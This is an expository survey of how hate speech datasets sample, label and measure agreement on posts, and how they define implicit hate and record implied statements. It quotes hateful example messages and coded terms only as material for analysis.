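# How hate speech datasets record or omit the reasoning from a message to its hateful meaning

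## How messages are labelled and how agreement is measured

Hate speech is speech that attacks a group or a person, or promotes hatred of them, because of an aspect of identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) uses roughly this definition, though no definition is generally accepted. Platforms receive far more posts than moderators can read, and since the early 2010s researchers have built classifiers, programs that assign a post to a category such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Most of these programs learn from examples. People read and label thousands of posts, and researchers use the labelled collection, called a dataset, to train and test classifiers.

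Some hateful posts contain a slur or an open insult, while others leave the reader to infer the hostility. Researchers call the second kind implicit hate, though datasets define it differently. Much of what a dataset records about these posts depends on what researchers ask the annotators and how much of their answers they keep.

### One post through the pipeline

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) open *Social Bias Frames* with the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", from which they expect most listeners to infer that women candidates are less qualified.

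Before annotators can label a post, it has to be in the sample. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that less than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. Annotators working through a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless messages, so most researchers search for posts that are more likely to be hateful. Of the 135 datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), 73 relied at least partly on keyword searches. If the keywords are slurs, the search misses hateful messages that contain none, such as the sentence about hiring.

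In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) built their Implicit Hate Corpus differently. They collected 4,748,226 tweets from the accounts of prominent US hate groups and kept those containing words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed tweets that an existing classifier judged offensive or that contained a term from either of two lists of profanity and slurs. The hiring post could pass that filter if a hate group had posted it.

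An annotation scheme consists of the questions that annotators answer and the definitions and instructions they are given. ElSherief and colleagues gave their annotators a definition of hate speech and examples of explicit, implicit and non-hateful posts, and admitted only people who scored at least 90% on a five-question test. Other teams revise their guidelines after a trial run. For *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, researchers tested their definitions on 250 tweets before three native speakers labelled all 10,000.

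Three annotators now read the hiring post separately. Suppose two choose "implicit hate" and one chooses "not hate". The dataset stores the post with only the majority label, "implicit hate".

In the last step, ElSherief and colleagues used 60% of their data to train classifiers, 20% to tune them and 20% to test them. Their main classifier was BERT, a language model already trained on general text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the stored label. For the hiring post, the target is 100% "implicit hate", the same as if all three annotators had agreed. The basic BERT classifier reached 78.3% accuracy at separating implicit hate from non-hate, where accuracy is the share of its answers that matched the stored labels.

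A label gives only the category of the post. An implied statement is a short sentence in which an annotator writes what the post implies about a group, here that women are less qualified. The reasoning connects the message to the implied statement and the label. In this case, hiring more women would require lower standards only if those women fell short of the present ones, and belittling women's competence counts as hateful under the definition in use. ElSherief and colleagues compared 13 English datasets, including their own, and found implied statements only in theirs and in Sap and colleagues' dataset. Their comparison did not cover reasoning.

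### Who annotates, and what the vote discards

Many annotators are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others are students or research assistants trained by the researchers, specialists in a relevant field, or the researchers themselves. Yin and Zubiaga list the annotators of 15 well-known datasets. Crowdworkers labelled seven and experts labelled six. They count the datasets' creators as experts. For the other two, the descriptions don't make clear who did the labelling.

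The choice between a small hand-picked pool of annotators and a crowd affects what a label means. With a small pool, researchers can hold meetings and train everyone to read the guidelines the same way. A crowd may bring a wider range of readings, but Wang and colleagues point out that this is not automatic, and 78 of their 135 datasets came with no information on annotators' demographics. Sap and colleagues did collect this information, and their workers, all in the United States or Canada, were 55% women and 82% White.

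ElSherief and colleagues had crowdworkers sort tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. When crowdworkers tried to sort implicit hate into six finer categories, agreement was below 30%, so the team hired three research assistants and trained them on seven pilot batches. Each assistant then labelled a separate share of the tweets. Many of the fine-grained labels in the corpus therefore record only one person's reading.

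When several people label the same post, researchers most often settle disagreements by majority vote. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in additional annotators, eight whose researchers held meetings to resolve disagreements, and nine that discarded the disputed posts. Discarding these posts removes the kind of ambiguous messages that a classifier will have to classify in use.

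A majority vote keeps the winning answer but drops the margin, the dissenter's identity and any reason the dissenter had. In the Implicit Hate Corpus, all three crowdworkers agreed on 45.6% of tweets, and at least two agreed on 95.3%. A two-to-one vote therefore decided about half of all the tweets, and slightly more than half of the stored labels. On the remaining 4.7% of tweets, the three workers gave three different answers.

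*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines how majority-vote labels affect a classifier. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels was right on 69% of the test posts overall, but on about 80% of those where the workers had been unanimous and about 58% of the others.

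Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts a classifier as wrong when it gives the minority's answer on a disputed post. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a second classifier on the proportions of the vote (0.67 hate speech and 0.33 offensive, for instance), but this did not help much. Its accuracy on disputed posts was still about 58%, measured against the same majority labels.

### Agreement between two annotators

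Researchers usually publish a measure of inter-annotator agreement with a dataset. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label. But people who label at random also agree some of the time, and very often when one category is much more common than the other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It applies to two annotators who label the same posts:

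kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the percentage agreement written as a proportion. "Expected" is the agreement that would occur by chance if each annotator used each label at their own usual rate but ignored the posts. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

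Suppose two pairs of annotators each label 100 posts. In the first pair, each person marks 50 posts hateful, and the two disagree on 20 posts. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 for "hateful" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "not hateful", or 0.50. In the second pair, each person marks five posts hateful, with two posts in common. The agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 plus 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905.

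| | Hate is common | Hate is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Posts each annotator marks hateful | 50 | 5 |
| Both say hateful | 40 | 2 |
| Both say not hateful | 40 | 92 |
| They disagree | 20 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37 |

The pair with 94% agreement, whose sample contains little hate, has a much lower kappa because they agree on only two of the eight posts that at least one of them marked hateful. When hate is common, the annotators agree on 40 of 60 such posts. If the first pair had each marked five different posts as hateful, with none in common, they would still have agreed on 90% of the sample. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, use the same proportions to show that 90% agreement can be worse than chance.

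Kappa is also unstable when hate is this rare. If the second pair had agreed on three hateful posts instead of two, their kappa would have been 0.58. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, recommends publishing a confidence interval with every agreement figure for reasons like this.

### More than two annotators

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If three annotators split two to one on a post, one of their three pairs agrees, so the post scores 0.33. A unanimous post scores 1. The observed agreement is the average score over all posts. To calculate the expected agreement, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels into one set of rates, whereas Cohen kept a separate set for each annotator. This rarely changes the result much. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, the pooled method gives 0.341 and Cohen's gives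 0.348.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It allows any number of annotators and missing answers, which suits crowdsourcing, where few workers see every post. It can also weight disagreements by severity, so that "yes" against "no" counts more than "yes" against "maybe". With unordered categories and no missing answers, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For the pair above who each marked five posts hateful, alpha is also about 0.37.

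Sap and colleagues published both percentage agreement and alpha for their dataset, the Social Bias Inference Corpus. For one question, three crowdworkers per post judged whether the author seemed to belong to the group that the post was about. They agreed 94% of the time, yet alpha was 0.17. Only about 5% of the answers were "yes", and Sap and colleagues attribute the low alpha to this imbalance and to the difficulty of the question.

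The question of whether a post was lewd allows a rough check on that explanation. Workers also agreed on it 94% of the time, but 7.9% of the answers were "yes" and alpha was 0.62. If each question is treated as having only two answers, the kappa formula with 94% agreement gives about 0.32 at the other question's 4.6% rate of "yes" and about 0.59 at 7.9%. So a difference of three percentage points in how common "yes" was could account for much of the gap between the two alphas, though probably not all of it.

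### Is the low figure a fault of the statistic?

Statisticians disagree about how to read such cases, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) sets out the two positions. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as though annotators assigned every label at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when nearly all the items are alike.

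Gwet's coefficient, AC1, uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which falls as one category comes to dominate. AC1 and Fleiss' kappa can differ widely on real data. Rahman and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each tweet as hateful or not. Raw agreement was 72%, Fleiss' kappa was 0.16 and AC1 was 0.58. These figures imply that expected chance agreement was about 0.67 for Fleiss' kappa and about 0.33 for AC1.

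For the invented pair who each marked five posts hateful, AC1 would be 0.93 and kappa 0.37. Most of the 0.93 comes from the 92 posts that neither thought hateful. Kappa seems the more useful warning for a dataset meant to pick out hate, but the plain counts of who marked what are more useful than either score.

Rahman and colleagues also caution against comparing kappas across studies, because kappa depends on how often annotators use each category, which in turn depends on sampling. A team that fills its dataset with posts from hate forums can expect a higher kappa than a team that samples at random, even if the annotators are equally careful.

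### The intraclass correlation

Some teams use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which James classes as a measure for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between posts rather than between annotators rating the same post. If B is the variance between posts and W is the variance within a post, the simplest version for a single annotator, ICC(1,1), is B / (B + W). For the average of k annotators, ICC(1,k) is B / (B + W/k).

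Averaging cancels out individual raters' quirks, so the second figure is higher whenever B is above zero. In the *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a collection of acted voice recordings, the same ratings gave 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average.

For the Implicit Hate Corpus, ElSherief and colleagues published the averaged form of the ICC. Their ICC(1,k) was 0.616, which they describe as moderate. They give k as 118, apparently the number of crowdworkers who took part, although only three labelled each tweet. If the average is over those three, the reliability of a single worker is about 0.35.

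### What a good score establishes

There are verbal scales for these coefficients, from "poor" to "almost perfect", and computational linguists have often treated 0.67 as the minimum acceptable value. The kappa of 0.69 for hate in *ParsHate* meets that standard, but the average alpha of 0.45 in the Social Bias Inference Corpus does not. James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted, and there is good reason to doubt them because the coefficients depend on how common a category is.

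Even a high score shows only that annotators are consistent. Artstein and Poesio observe that two people may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons. One might mark the hiring post hateful because it belittles women's ability, and another because it sounds like something a hate group would post. They would still count as agreeing under every statistic described here.

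## When a hateful meaning counts as implicit

ElSherief and colleagues give "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as an example of implicit hate. Whether it is implicit depends on the test. Under a lexical test, a hateful message is implicit if it contains no slur or other openly hateful word. Under an inferential test, it is implicit if readers have to work out the hateful meaning because the message does not state it. The example has no such word but states what its writer wants, so it is implicit only under the lexical test. The tests often give the same answer, and most published definitions mix them.

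### Definitions in use

Later researchers often start from the definition in *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which calls abuse explicit if it is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", as with racial or homophobic slurs, and implicit if it "does not immediately imply or denote abuse". The paper compares this to the difference between a word's denotation, its literal meaning, and its connotation, the cultural associations it carries. This test is inferential, but the paper also adds the lexical test by including a lack of profanity or hateful terms, alongside ambiguity and sarcasm, in its list of things that can obscure abuse.

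In *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017) also combine the two. They write that readers can recognise explicit hate by a clearly hateful word or phrase, whereas implicit hate requires understanding how the words of the message work together. In one of their implicit examples, the writer complains that affirmative action produces "second rate doctors". The reader has to infer which group is meant, but the insult is stated.

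Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) use the simplest lexical rule in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* They marked an offensive tweet as explicit if it contained a profanity or a slur, and as implicit otherwise. As a first step towards their own dataset, AbuseEval, they applied this rule to the offensive tweets in an existing collection, OLID. In the training data, 1,499 of 4,400 offensive tweets (34%) were implicit. The annotators were not native English speakers, so they looked up unfamiliar expressions in Urban Dictionary, a crowdsourced dictionary of slang. The rule leaves little room for judgement, but some of its results are odd. For example, a tweet containing "damn she is hot af" is explicit because of "damn" and the abbreviation "af", although it reads as crude admiration.

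The rule does help to show how well a list of bad words could detect offensive tweets. Caselli and colleagues estimated that a perfect dictionary of slurs and profanities would reach an F1 score of 0.783 on OLID's offensive test tweets. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that are flagged. The best entry in a competition on the same data reached about 0.751. The estimate seems to assume that the dictionary would never flag an inoffensive tweet, which is optimistic, since the team found profanities in some inoffensive tweets.

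ElSherief and colleagues define implicit hate by its "coded or indirect language", so the test is whether readers must infer the hateful meaning. The test they gave crowdworkers was closer to checking for particular words. They told workers that implicit hate attacks people without relying on explicit keywords, while explicit hate uses either offensive keywords or open expressions of hatred. One of their examples of explicit hate declares hatred of "all brown people" without using a slur, so a worker who followed it could reasonably have marked the immigration sentence as explicit.

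The workers' answers suggest that many of them considered more than whether a tweet contained a slur or profanity. ElSherief and colleagues had removed tweets containing listed slurs and profanities, yet the workers labelled 933 of the remaining tweets as explicit hate. Some of these may contain words that the lists missed, but others were presumably plain statements of hatred.

The guidelines for *ParsHate*, a 2026 dataset, show the same mixture. Annotators marked the words that expressed the hate, which in explicit tweets were usually openly hateful vocabulary. In implicit tweets, they looked for the shortest metaphor, sarcastic phrase or cultural reference that expressed the hostility. If they could not isolate one, they marked the smallest hostile clause, so a tweet could be implicit without a figure of speech.

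*Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) comes closer to defining implicit abuse purely by whether the reader must infer the harmful meaning. It defines explicit abuse as direct and leaving no doubt about the harmful intent. "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" is explicit, though it contains no slur or swear word. The paper's example of implicit abuse is a remark that someone of the reader's background must find a task challenging.

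### An open demand without a slur

The immigration sentence is implicit under the lexical test, but at least its demand is explicit under the inferential one. ElSherief and colleagues put the sentence in their category of threats and intimidation, which covers the removal of rights and opportunities as well as subtler threats. They contrast such messages with openly violent threats, but a non-violent message can still state its meaning outright.

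Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) draw the line differently in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, a study of comments on Maltese news sites. They class both an appeal to kill every member of a minority and an appeal to make them all feel unwelcome as explicit incitement. Their annotators record how a comment expresses a negative attitude, choosing from derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat, and do not have to decide whether it is implicit. The immigration sentence would be a suggestion, and they treat a suggestion directed against a protected group as incitement to hatred.

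Waseem and colleagues list a similar demand, "Send them all back home", as implicit because "them" refers to an ethnic group that the message does not name. This reason does not apply to the immigration sentence, which names its target, and their definition does not clearly settle whether that sentence is implicit.

### Entailment, presupposition and implicature

Philosophers of language have more precise terms for the ways a sentence can convey something. One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is. For example, "all immigration of non-whites should end" entails "the immigration of non-white nurses should end." A writer who asserts the first is committed to the second, even without mentioning nurses.

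A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. In one tweet in the Implicit Hate Corpus, the writer asks someone to tell Black people in Chicago "to stop killing one another". The word "stop" presupposes that they have been doing so. Presuppositions usually remain when the sentence becomes a question or a denial. "Have they stopped killing one another?" and "They have not stopped killing one another" both take the killing for granted. A writer can convey a stereotype this way without asserting it.

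The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term conversational implicature in his 1967 lectures. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be relevant and informative, and they look for a meaning that fits this assumption. In the hiring post, the writer never says that women are less qualified, but readers infer it when they consider why the writer mentioned lower standards.

To tell these apart, philosophers try to cancel the supposed implication by adding a denial.

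- **Entailment:** "All immigration of non-whites should be ended, but non-white nurses should be free to come" is a contradiction.
- **Presupposition:** "They have stopped killing one another, though they never did so" makes no sense. "They haven't stopped killing one another, because they never started" does, so a denial can cancel a presupposition that a plain assertion cannot.
- **Implicature:** "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women, and we won't need to, because plenty of women already meet them" is perfectly coherent.

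The same flexibility lets a hostile writer deny a hateful meaning they intended. Someone challenged about the hiring post can reply that they were only talking about standards. ElSherief and colleagues note that extremist groups use coded language partly for this "plausible deniability". An insincere denial can pass the test, which checks only whether the denial is consistent with the words.

In the immigration sentence, the writer cannot cancel the demand without contradiction, but could cancel the belief that non-white people are inferior or dangerous by adding "and so should all immigration of whites". That addition would not contradict the sentence, though it would be odd coming from a white nationalist.

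The definition of hate speech determines which of the two meanings matters. An annotator first has to work out what the words imply (the interpretive step) and then judge whether that is hateful under the definition (the evaluative step). If the definition covers calls to exclude a racial group, the demand is enough and needs almost no interpretation. If it covers only disparagement, the annotator has to infer the belief behind the demand.

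### Words that only insiders recognise

Coded terms fit neither test well. Waseem and colleagues cite users of the forum 4chan who wrote "skypes" for Jews and "googles" for Black people. ElSherief and colleagues mention the hashtag #WPWW, short for "white pride world wide", and triple parentheses around a word, which are an antisemitic symbol. They found coded symbols in 15 of 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed.

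To an insider, "skypes" works much like a slur, and a call to gas them is an open call for murder. An outsider may guess from the rest of the message that the word stands for some group, but can't work out which one by reasoning carefully about the sentence, because that requires knowing the word's coded meaning. Testing whether the hateful meaning can be cancelled helps little here, because a writer who claims to have meant the software is choosing between two senses of a word, as one can with any ambiguous word.

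A coded term can also move from implicit to explicit as it becomes better known. Under the rule of Caselli and colleagues, a message using the term would be implicit before Urban Dictionary had an entry for it, but explicit if annotators later looked up the term and recognised it as a slur from its entry.

### ISHate and its 18 properties

In *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) tried to define implicit hate speech more precisely. They relabelled messages from seven existing datasets to create ISHate, which has 11,247 hateful messages. They define explicit messages as those that use words whose dictionary meaning is hateful. Implicit messages go beyond the literal meaning of the words, often through figurative language such as irony.

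Ocampo and colleagues treat subtlety as separate from implicitness. A subtle message may be literal, but its wording or sentence structure makes the meaning hard to grasp. In one message that they label explicit and subtle, the writer claims not to know American law before using a racist slur. In another, the writer claims they can't tell North Florida from Nigeria. Ocampo and colleagues label that message implicit but not subtle, because it is ironic but makes its point plainly.

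An expert linguist then marked which of 18 properties each of the 1,238 implicit messages had. On average, each message had about three.

| Property | What it covers | Share of implicit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | A conclusion the reader has to draw | 58.9% |
| Context | Surrounding text that would clarify the meaning | 48.6% |
| Sentiment | An attitude or judgement prompted by feeling | 46.0% |
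| Exaggeration | Overstatement | 29.0% |
| Irony | Words that mean something other than they say | 22.2% |
| Extralinguistic knowledge | Knowledge that the wording does not express | 15.6% |
| Black humour | Jokes about death, disease, disability or war | 11.6% |
| Rhetorical question | A question that expects no answer | 10.8% |
| Visual signs | Punctuation, quotation marks or capitals used for effect | 9.9% |
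| Humiliation | Making someone look stupid or feel ashamed | 9.3% |
| Antithesis | A contrast built from parallel phrases | 7.8% |
| Metaphor | Describing one thing as another | 7.5% |
| Sarcasm | Bitter mockery | 6.9% |
| Fallacy | A plausible argument that does not hold | 6.0% |
| Euphemism | A mild expression for something unpleasant | 4.5% |
| Circumlocution | Far more words than necessary | 3.3% |
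| Metonymy | Naming a thing by something associated with it | 0.5% |
| Synecdoche | A part that stands for the whole, or the reverse | 0.1% |

The list is useful for describing messages, but it mixes different kinds of properties. Metaphor and antithesis are devices a writer uses, context and extralinguistic knowledge are things a reader needs, and sentiment and humiliation could also describe an explicit insult. In addition, 41% of the implicit messages do not have the property "inference", which is puzzling if implicit hate is hate that readers must infer. The linguist may have reserved that property for cases that none of the others explained, but the published definition of an inference is only "something that is inferred".

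The immigration sentence fits neither ISHate's definition of explicit hate speech nor its definition of implicit hate speech, since it has no hateful word and no figure of speech. Ocampo and colleagues' relabelling of messages from the Implicit Hate Corpus gives some indication of how their annotators handled such cases. They took only messages labelled as implicit, and 617 remained after they had checked that these met their definition of hate speech. Their annotators classed 317 of the 617 as explicit. ElSherief and colleagues had filtered out most slurs beforehand, so many of the 317 were probably open statements in ordinary words.

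### Three places a hateful meaning can come from

In *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) ask where the hateful meaning comes from instead of whether it is implicit. This is one of several questions in a schema for describing what a message implies. They distinguish three sources.

**Form** is the choice of words. Someone who tells a timid person to "stop being such a little b*tch" may not mean to say anything about women, but the gendered insult links women with cowardice.

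**Standing meaning** is what a sentence means regardless of the conversation around it. Schouten and colleagues give the example of a message from the Implicit Hate Corpus that says Jews should be evicted from white countries. It has no bad words, but its meaning is "in plain sight", and changing almost any word could make the assertion harmless. The immigration sentence is another example.

**Utterance meaning** depends on the conversation. In one exchange, a user says that a woman deserves to be hit in the face with a chair, and another replies, "A brick is more effective." Someone who reads only the reply can't tell that it is about hitting a woman.

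The lexical and inferential tests sometimes give different results. The reply about the brick is implicit under both. The eviction message is implicit under the lexical test but explicit under the inferential one. The gendered insult is explicit under the lexical test because it contains an offensive word, but implicit under the inferential test because a reader has to infer the claim about women.

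The three sources do not cover every case. Schouten and colleagues add "cause" as an origin for the category of condescending explanations given by men to women, because the sexist implication there comes from the man's apparent motive. The sources also do not exactly match the philosophers' terms. Entailments belong to standing meaning, and most conversational implicatures seem to belong to utterance meaning. But the hiring post carries its implicature without any earlier message, so two annotators could easily disagree about how to classify it.

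### What each definition lets in

The table compares the definitions on three kinds of hateful message. Some entries are inferences from the published examples, because few definitions address all three.

| Definition | Open demand, no slur | Term known only to insiders | Indirect message with a profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and colleagues | Unclear | Implicit | Can be implicit |
| Caselli and colleagues, rule for OLID | Implicit | Implicit, unless the annotators recognise it as a slur | Explicit |
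| ElSherief and colleagues | Implicit in their own example | Implicit | Probably explicit, but mostly filtered out |
| Ocampo and colleagues | Unclear, probably often explicit | Implicit | Explicit if the word itself is hateful |
| *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* | Explicit | Implicit | Unclear |

These differences strongly affect how common implicit hate appears to be. In the crowdworkers' labels for the Implicit Hate Corpus, 84% of the hateful tweets are implicit (4,909 of 5,842). The figure is 34% for the offensive tweets in OLID's training data and 11% for the hateful messages in ISHate. These percentages depend partly on what each dataset includes, so they don't show how much more indirect hate groups on Twitter are than the writers in ISHate. ElSherief and colleagues removed the most openly offensive tweets from the Implicit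 Hate Corpus before anyone labelled them, while the OLID figure includes profanity that attacks nobody.

The definition alone could account for much of the gap. If the 617 relabelled messages are typical of the Implicit Hate Corpus, the share of its hateful tweets that count as implicit would fall from 84% to about 41% under Ocampo and colleagues' definition.

How messages are sampled affects how many count as implicit, even when the definition stays the same. Within ISHate, 3% of the hateful messages from HatEval are implicit, compared with 20% of those from CONAN. HatEval includes tweets found by searching for derogatory keywords, while CONAN consists of hateful texts that people wrote for others to practise answering.

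A fair comparison requires the same people to apply the same rule to both datasets. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, did this with abusive messages from two datasets about COVID-19. They counted a message as explicit if it contained profanity, insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic. They counted the rest as implicit, such as a message insisting on the name "wuhanvirus". In one dataset, 15% of the abusive messages were implicit, and in the other, 92% were. Because the rule was the same, the gap reflects a real difference between the datasets. Neither percentage can be compared with the figures for OLID or the Implicit Hate Corpus, whose messages were not classified by whether a reader needed to know about COVID-19.

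## Implied statements and the steps they leave out

A label of implicit hate doesn't record what readers are supposed to infer, whichever definition researchers choose. The implied statements in the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the Implicit Hate Corpus record some of it. What these statements include and omit depends a good deal on how the researchers asked for them.

### The question tree of the Social Bias Inference Corpus

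Sap and colleagues gathered 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and known hate communities. Almost a third came from three Reddit forums for offensive jokes. Three crowdworkers per post answered the questions below, and some answers determined which questions came next.

| Question | Possible answers | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the post offend anyone? | Yes, maybe, no | Everyone |
| Did the author mean to offend? | Yes, probably, probably not, no | Everyone |
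| Does it contain or allude to sexual content? | Yes, maybe, no | Everyone |
| Could it offend a group, or does it only insult an individual? | Group, individual | Workers who found the post potentially offensive |
| Which group? | A choice from a list, or free text | Workers who answered "group" |
| Which stereotype of the group does the post refer to or imply? | Two to four short phrases per group | Workers who answered "group" |
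| Does the author seem to belong to the group? | Yes, maybe, no | Workers who answered "group" |

Sap and colleagues first asked whether a post could offend *anyone*, because earlier work had found that this wording catches more offensive posts. They asked about intent separately, since people can offend without meaning to. In one post, the writer complains that they can't pronounce Korean artists' names. The corpus labels it offensive but not intended to offend, and records the implied statement that Korean people "have weird names".

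Workers wrote each implied statement by completing a sentence that began with the name of the group. Their instructions were to use simple phrases and not to copy from the post. For a joke about Black people and shootings, the recorded phrases are "do drugs", "kill people" and "commit shootings". Sap and colleagues call these sentences "Hearst-like patterns", after the computer scientist Marti Hearst, who used fixed phrasings to find related words in large collections of text. The corpus contains about 34,000 different pairings of a group with a statement, covering 1,414 groups.

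The form asked which stereotype the post "referenced or implied", which it defined as traits that US society associates with the group, usually wrongly. An implied statement in this corpus may therefore be a stereotype that the post's author mentions without claiming it is true. If someone mentions a stereotype to ridicule it, a worker who finds the post potentially offensive could still write down the same phrase as for a post that endorses it.

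The order of the questions also limits which interpretations the corpus records, because workers write the implied statement only if they first judge the post to be potentially offensive. Suppose a worker reads the post about lowering standards to hire more women, understands that it implies women are less qualified, and considers this a harmless opinion. That worker answers "no" to the opening question and is never asked for the implied statement, so their answers look the same as those of someone who missed the implication.

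### A sentence pattern for 6,346 tweets

ElSherief and colleagues borrowed this question for the Implicit Hate Corpus. Their research assistants had sorted 6,346 tweets and posts into categories of implicit hate. Of these, 4,153 came from the original sample of hate groups' accounts. The team added the rest to fill out the rarer categories, using a classifier to find likely tweets and taking posts from other datasets, including Sap and colleagues' corpus.

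For each message, two annotators named the group it referred to and wrote what it implied about that group. They followed the pattern target + do/are/commit + predicate, which gives sentences such as "mexicans are incompetent" and "muslims are violent". The instructions also listed "have" and "kill" as verbs and described the list as incomplete, so annotators could use other verbs.

Sap and colleagues' workers first judged the message for themselves, whereas these annotators read on the form that it had already been categorised as implicit hate speech. They were then asked to infer the target and what the post was "actually implying". The published form has no option for an annotator who disagrees. Someone who saw nothing hateful in a tweet still had to give it a hateful meaning, and the corpus does not distinguish their sentence from one written by an annotator who was sure.

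The annotation form asked which group the post "refers to", which is not always the group it attacks. Many white nationalist tweets are about white people, so "white people" is a reasonable answer, but an annotator can also name the group under attack. One tweet predicts that white people will soon not be a majority anywhere, and the published statement for it is "minorities want to take over the world". Getting from the prediction to that statement requires several assumptions that the corpus doesn't record, including that minorities are acting together and that they want this outcome.

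### Implied meanings added to older datasets

In *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection*, Masud, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2023) wrote implied meanings for two datasets that had only labels. They covered all 798 tweets labelled as implicit abuse in Caselli and colleagues' AbuseEval and the 404 implicit posts in the Gab Hate Corpus, which has about 27,000 posts from the social network Gab. Their method, FiADD, trains a classifier to represent an implicit message similarly to its implied meaning.

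Two expert annotators wrote the sentences. Their guidelines required them to take the author's point of view, rely only on the post's content, connect the statement explicitly to the target, and include the broader abuse. They also had to balance varied wording against consistency for each target group. Taking the author's point of view removes one ambiguity of the earlier corpora, because annotators must write what the author means and not just which stereotype the post brings to mind.

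The annotators then exchanged 30 random statements per dataset and scored them from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.13 for AbuseEval and 4.07 for Gab. A third person, who had written none of the statements, gave slightly higher scores to a different sample. These scores show that one expert usually finds another's statement acceptable, but they don't show whether two experts would pass the harder test of writing the same statement.

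The published examples suggest what the experts considered a failure. A tweet that calls someone a traitor and mocks his opinion of himself became "He thinks highly of himself", which scored 2 because it left out the accusation of treason. A Gab post saying that Black people get their culture from rap and sport, and don't read books, became a statement that Black people don't read books and are less intellectual. That scored 5, although the reviewer suggested "Black people are illiterate" instead. The reviewer's version is a much stronger claim, and there is no record of how the annotator or the reviewer arrived at their wording.

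Masud and colleagues write that the implied meaning they produced "cannot be considered a comprehensive explanation for implicit hate" and describe it as a more explicit version of the underlying connotations.

A short statement is enough for some purposes. In *Distilling Implied Bias from Hate Speech for Counter Narrative Selection*, Akazawa, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023) wanted to match hateful posts with suitable replies from an existing collection. Short statements help with this because differently worded posts can share one. In one of their examples, a complaint that immigration is destroying British civilisation becomes "Immigration is bad."

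One study merged the implied statements from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the Implicit Hate Corpus. It kept only hateful posts with a single-sentence statement in strict subject–predicate–object form, about groups that its collection of replies also covered. This reduced 153,498 samples to 30,585, and the average statement was about five words long.

Four people then compared replies to 204 posts, choosing between two methods' suggestions at a time. Searching with both the post and its implied statement scored 203 points, against 187 for searching without the statement. The worst method, with 161 points, searched only hateful posts with the same or the most similar implied statements. Akazawa and colleagues think this left too few replies to choose from. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that a five-word statement drops details a good reply should address.

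### What the reasoning gap is

*HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) argues that the statements in both corpora have "reasoning gaps". It does not formally define the term, but it describes premises that annotators did not write down and readers have to supply. A message's reasoning gap consists of all the unrecorded premises and inferences that lead from the message to its implied statement or label.

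Classifiers trained to produce the implied statement as well as the label were only slightly better at detecting hate than classifiers trained on the label alone. Yang and colleagues suspected that the statements were too close to the conclusion to teach a model how to reach it, so they had a language model write out the steps in between. They argued that people fill in such steps without noticing, while language models lacked the social knowledge to do so. Their argument was about the models of 2023, but the steps are missing from the data, which matters just as much to a moderator who wants to check why somebody considered a post hateful.

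The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains the joke "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton", with the label "offensive" and the implied statement "black folks are slaves".

The opening line sounds like an ordinary question about taste. "Dark humour" usually means jokes about death and other grim subjects, so a reader expects an answer about how grim the writer's jokes are. The second line makes no sense as an answer, because humour can't pick anything. The reader has to go back and reread "dark" as a skin colour, so that "it" stands for a Black person. To connect the joke with slavery, the reader also needs to know that enslaved Black people were forced to pick cotton in the United States.

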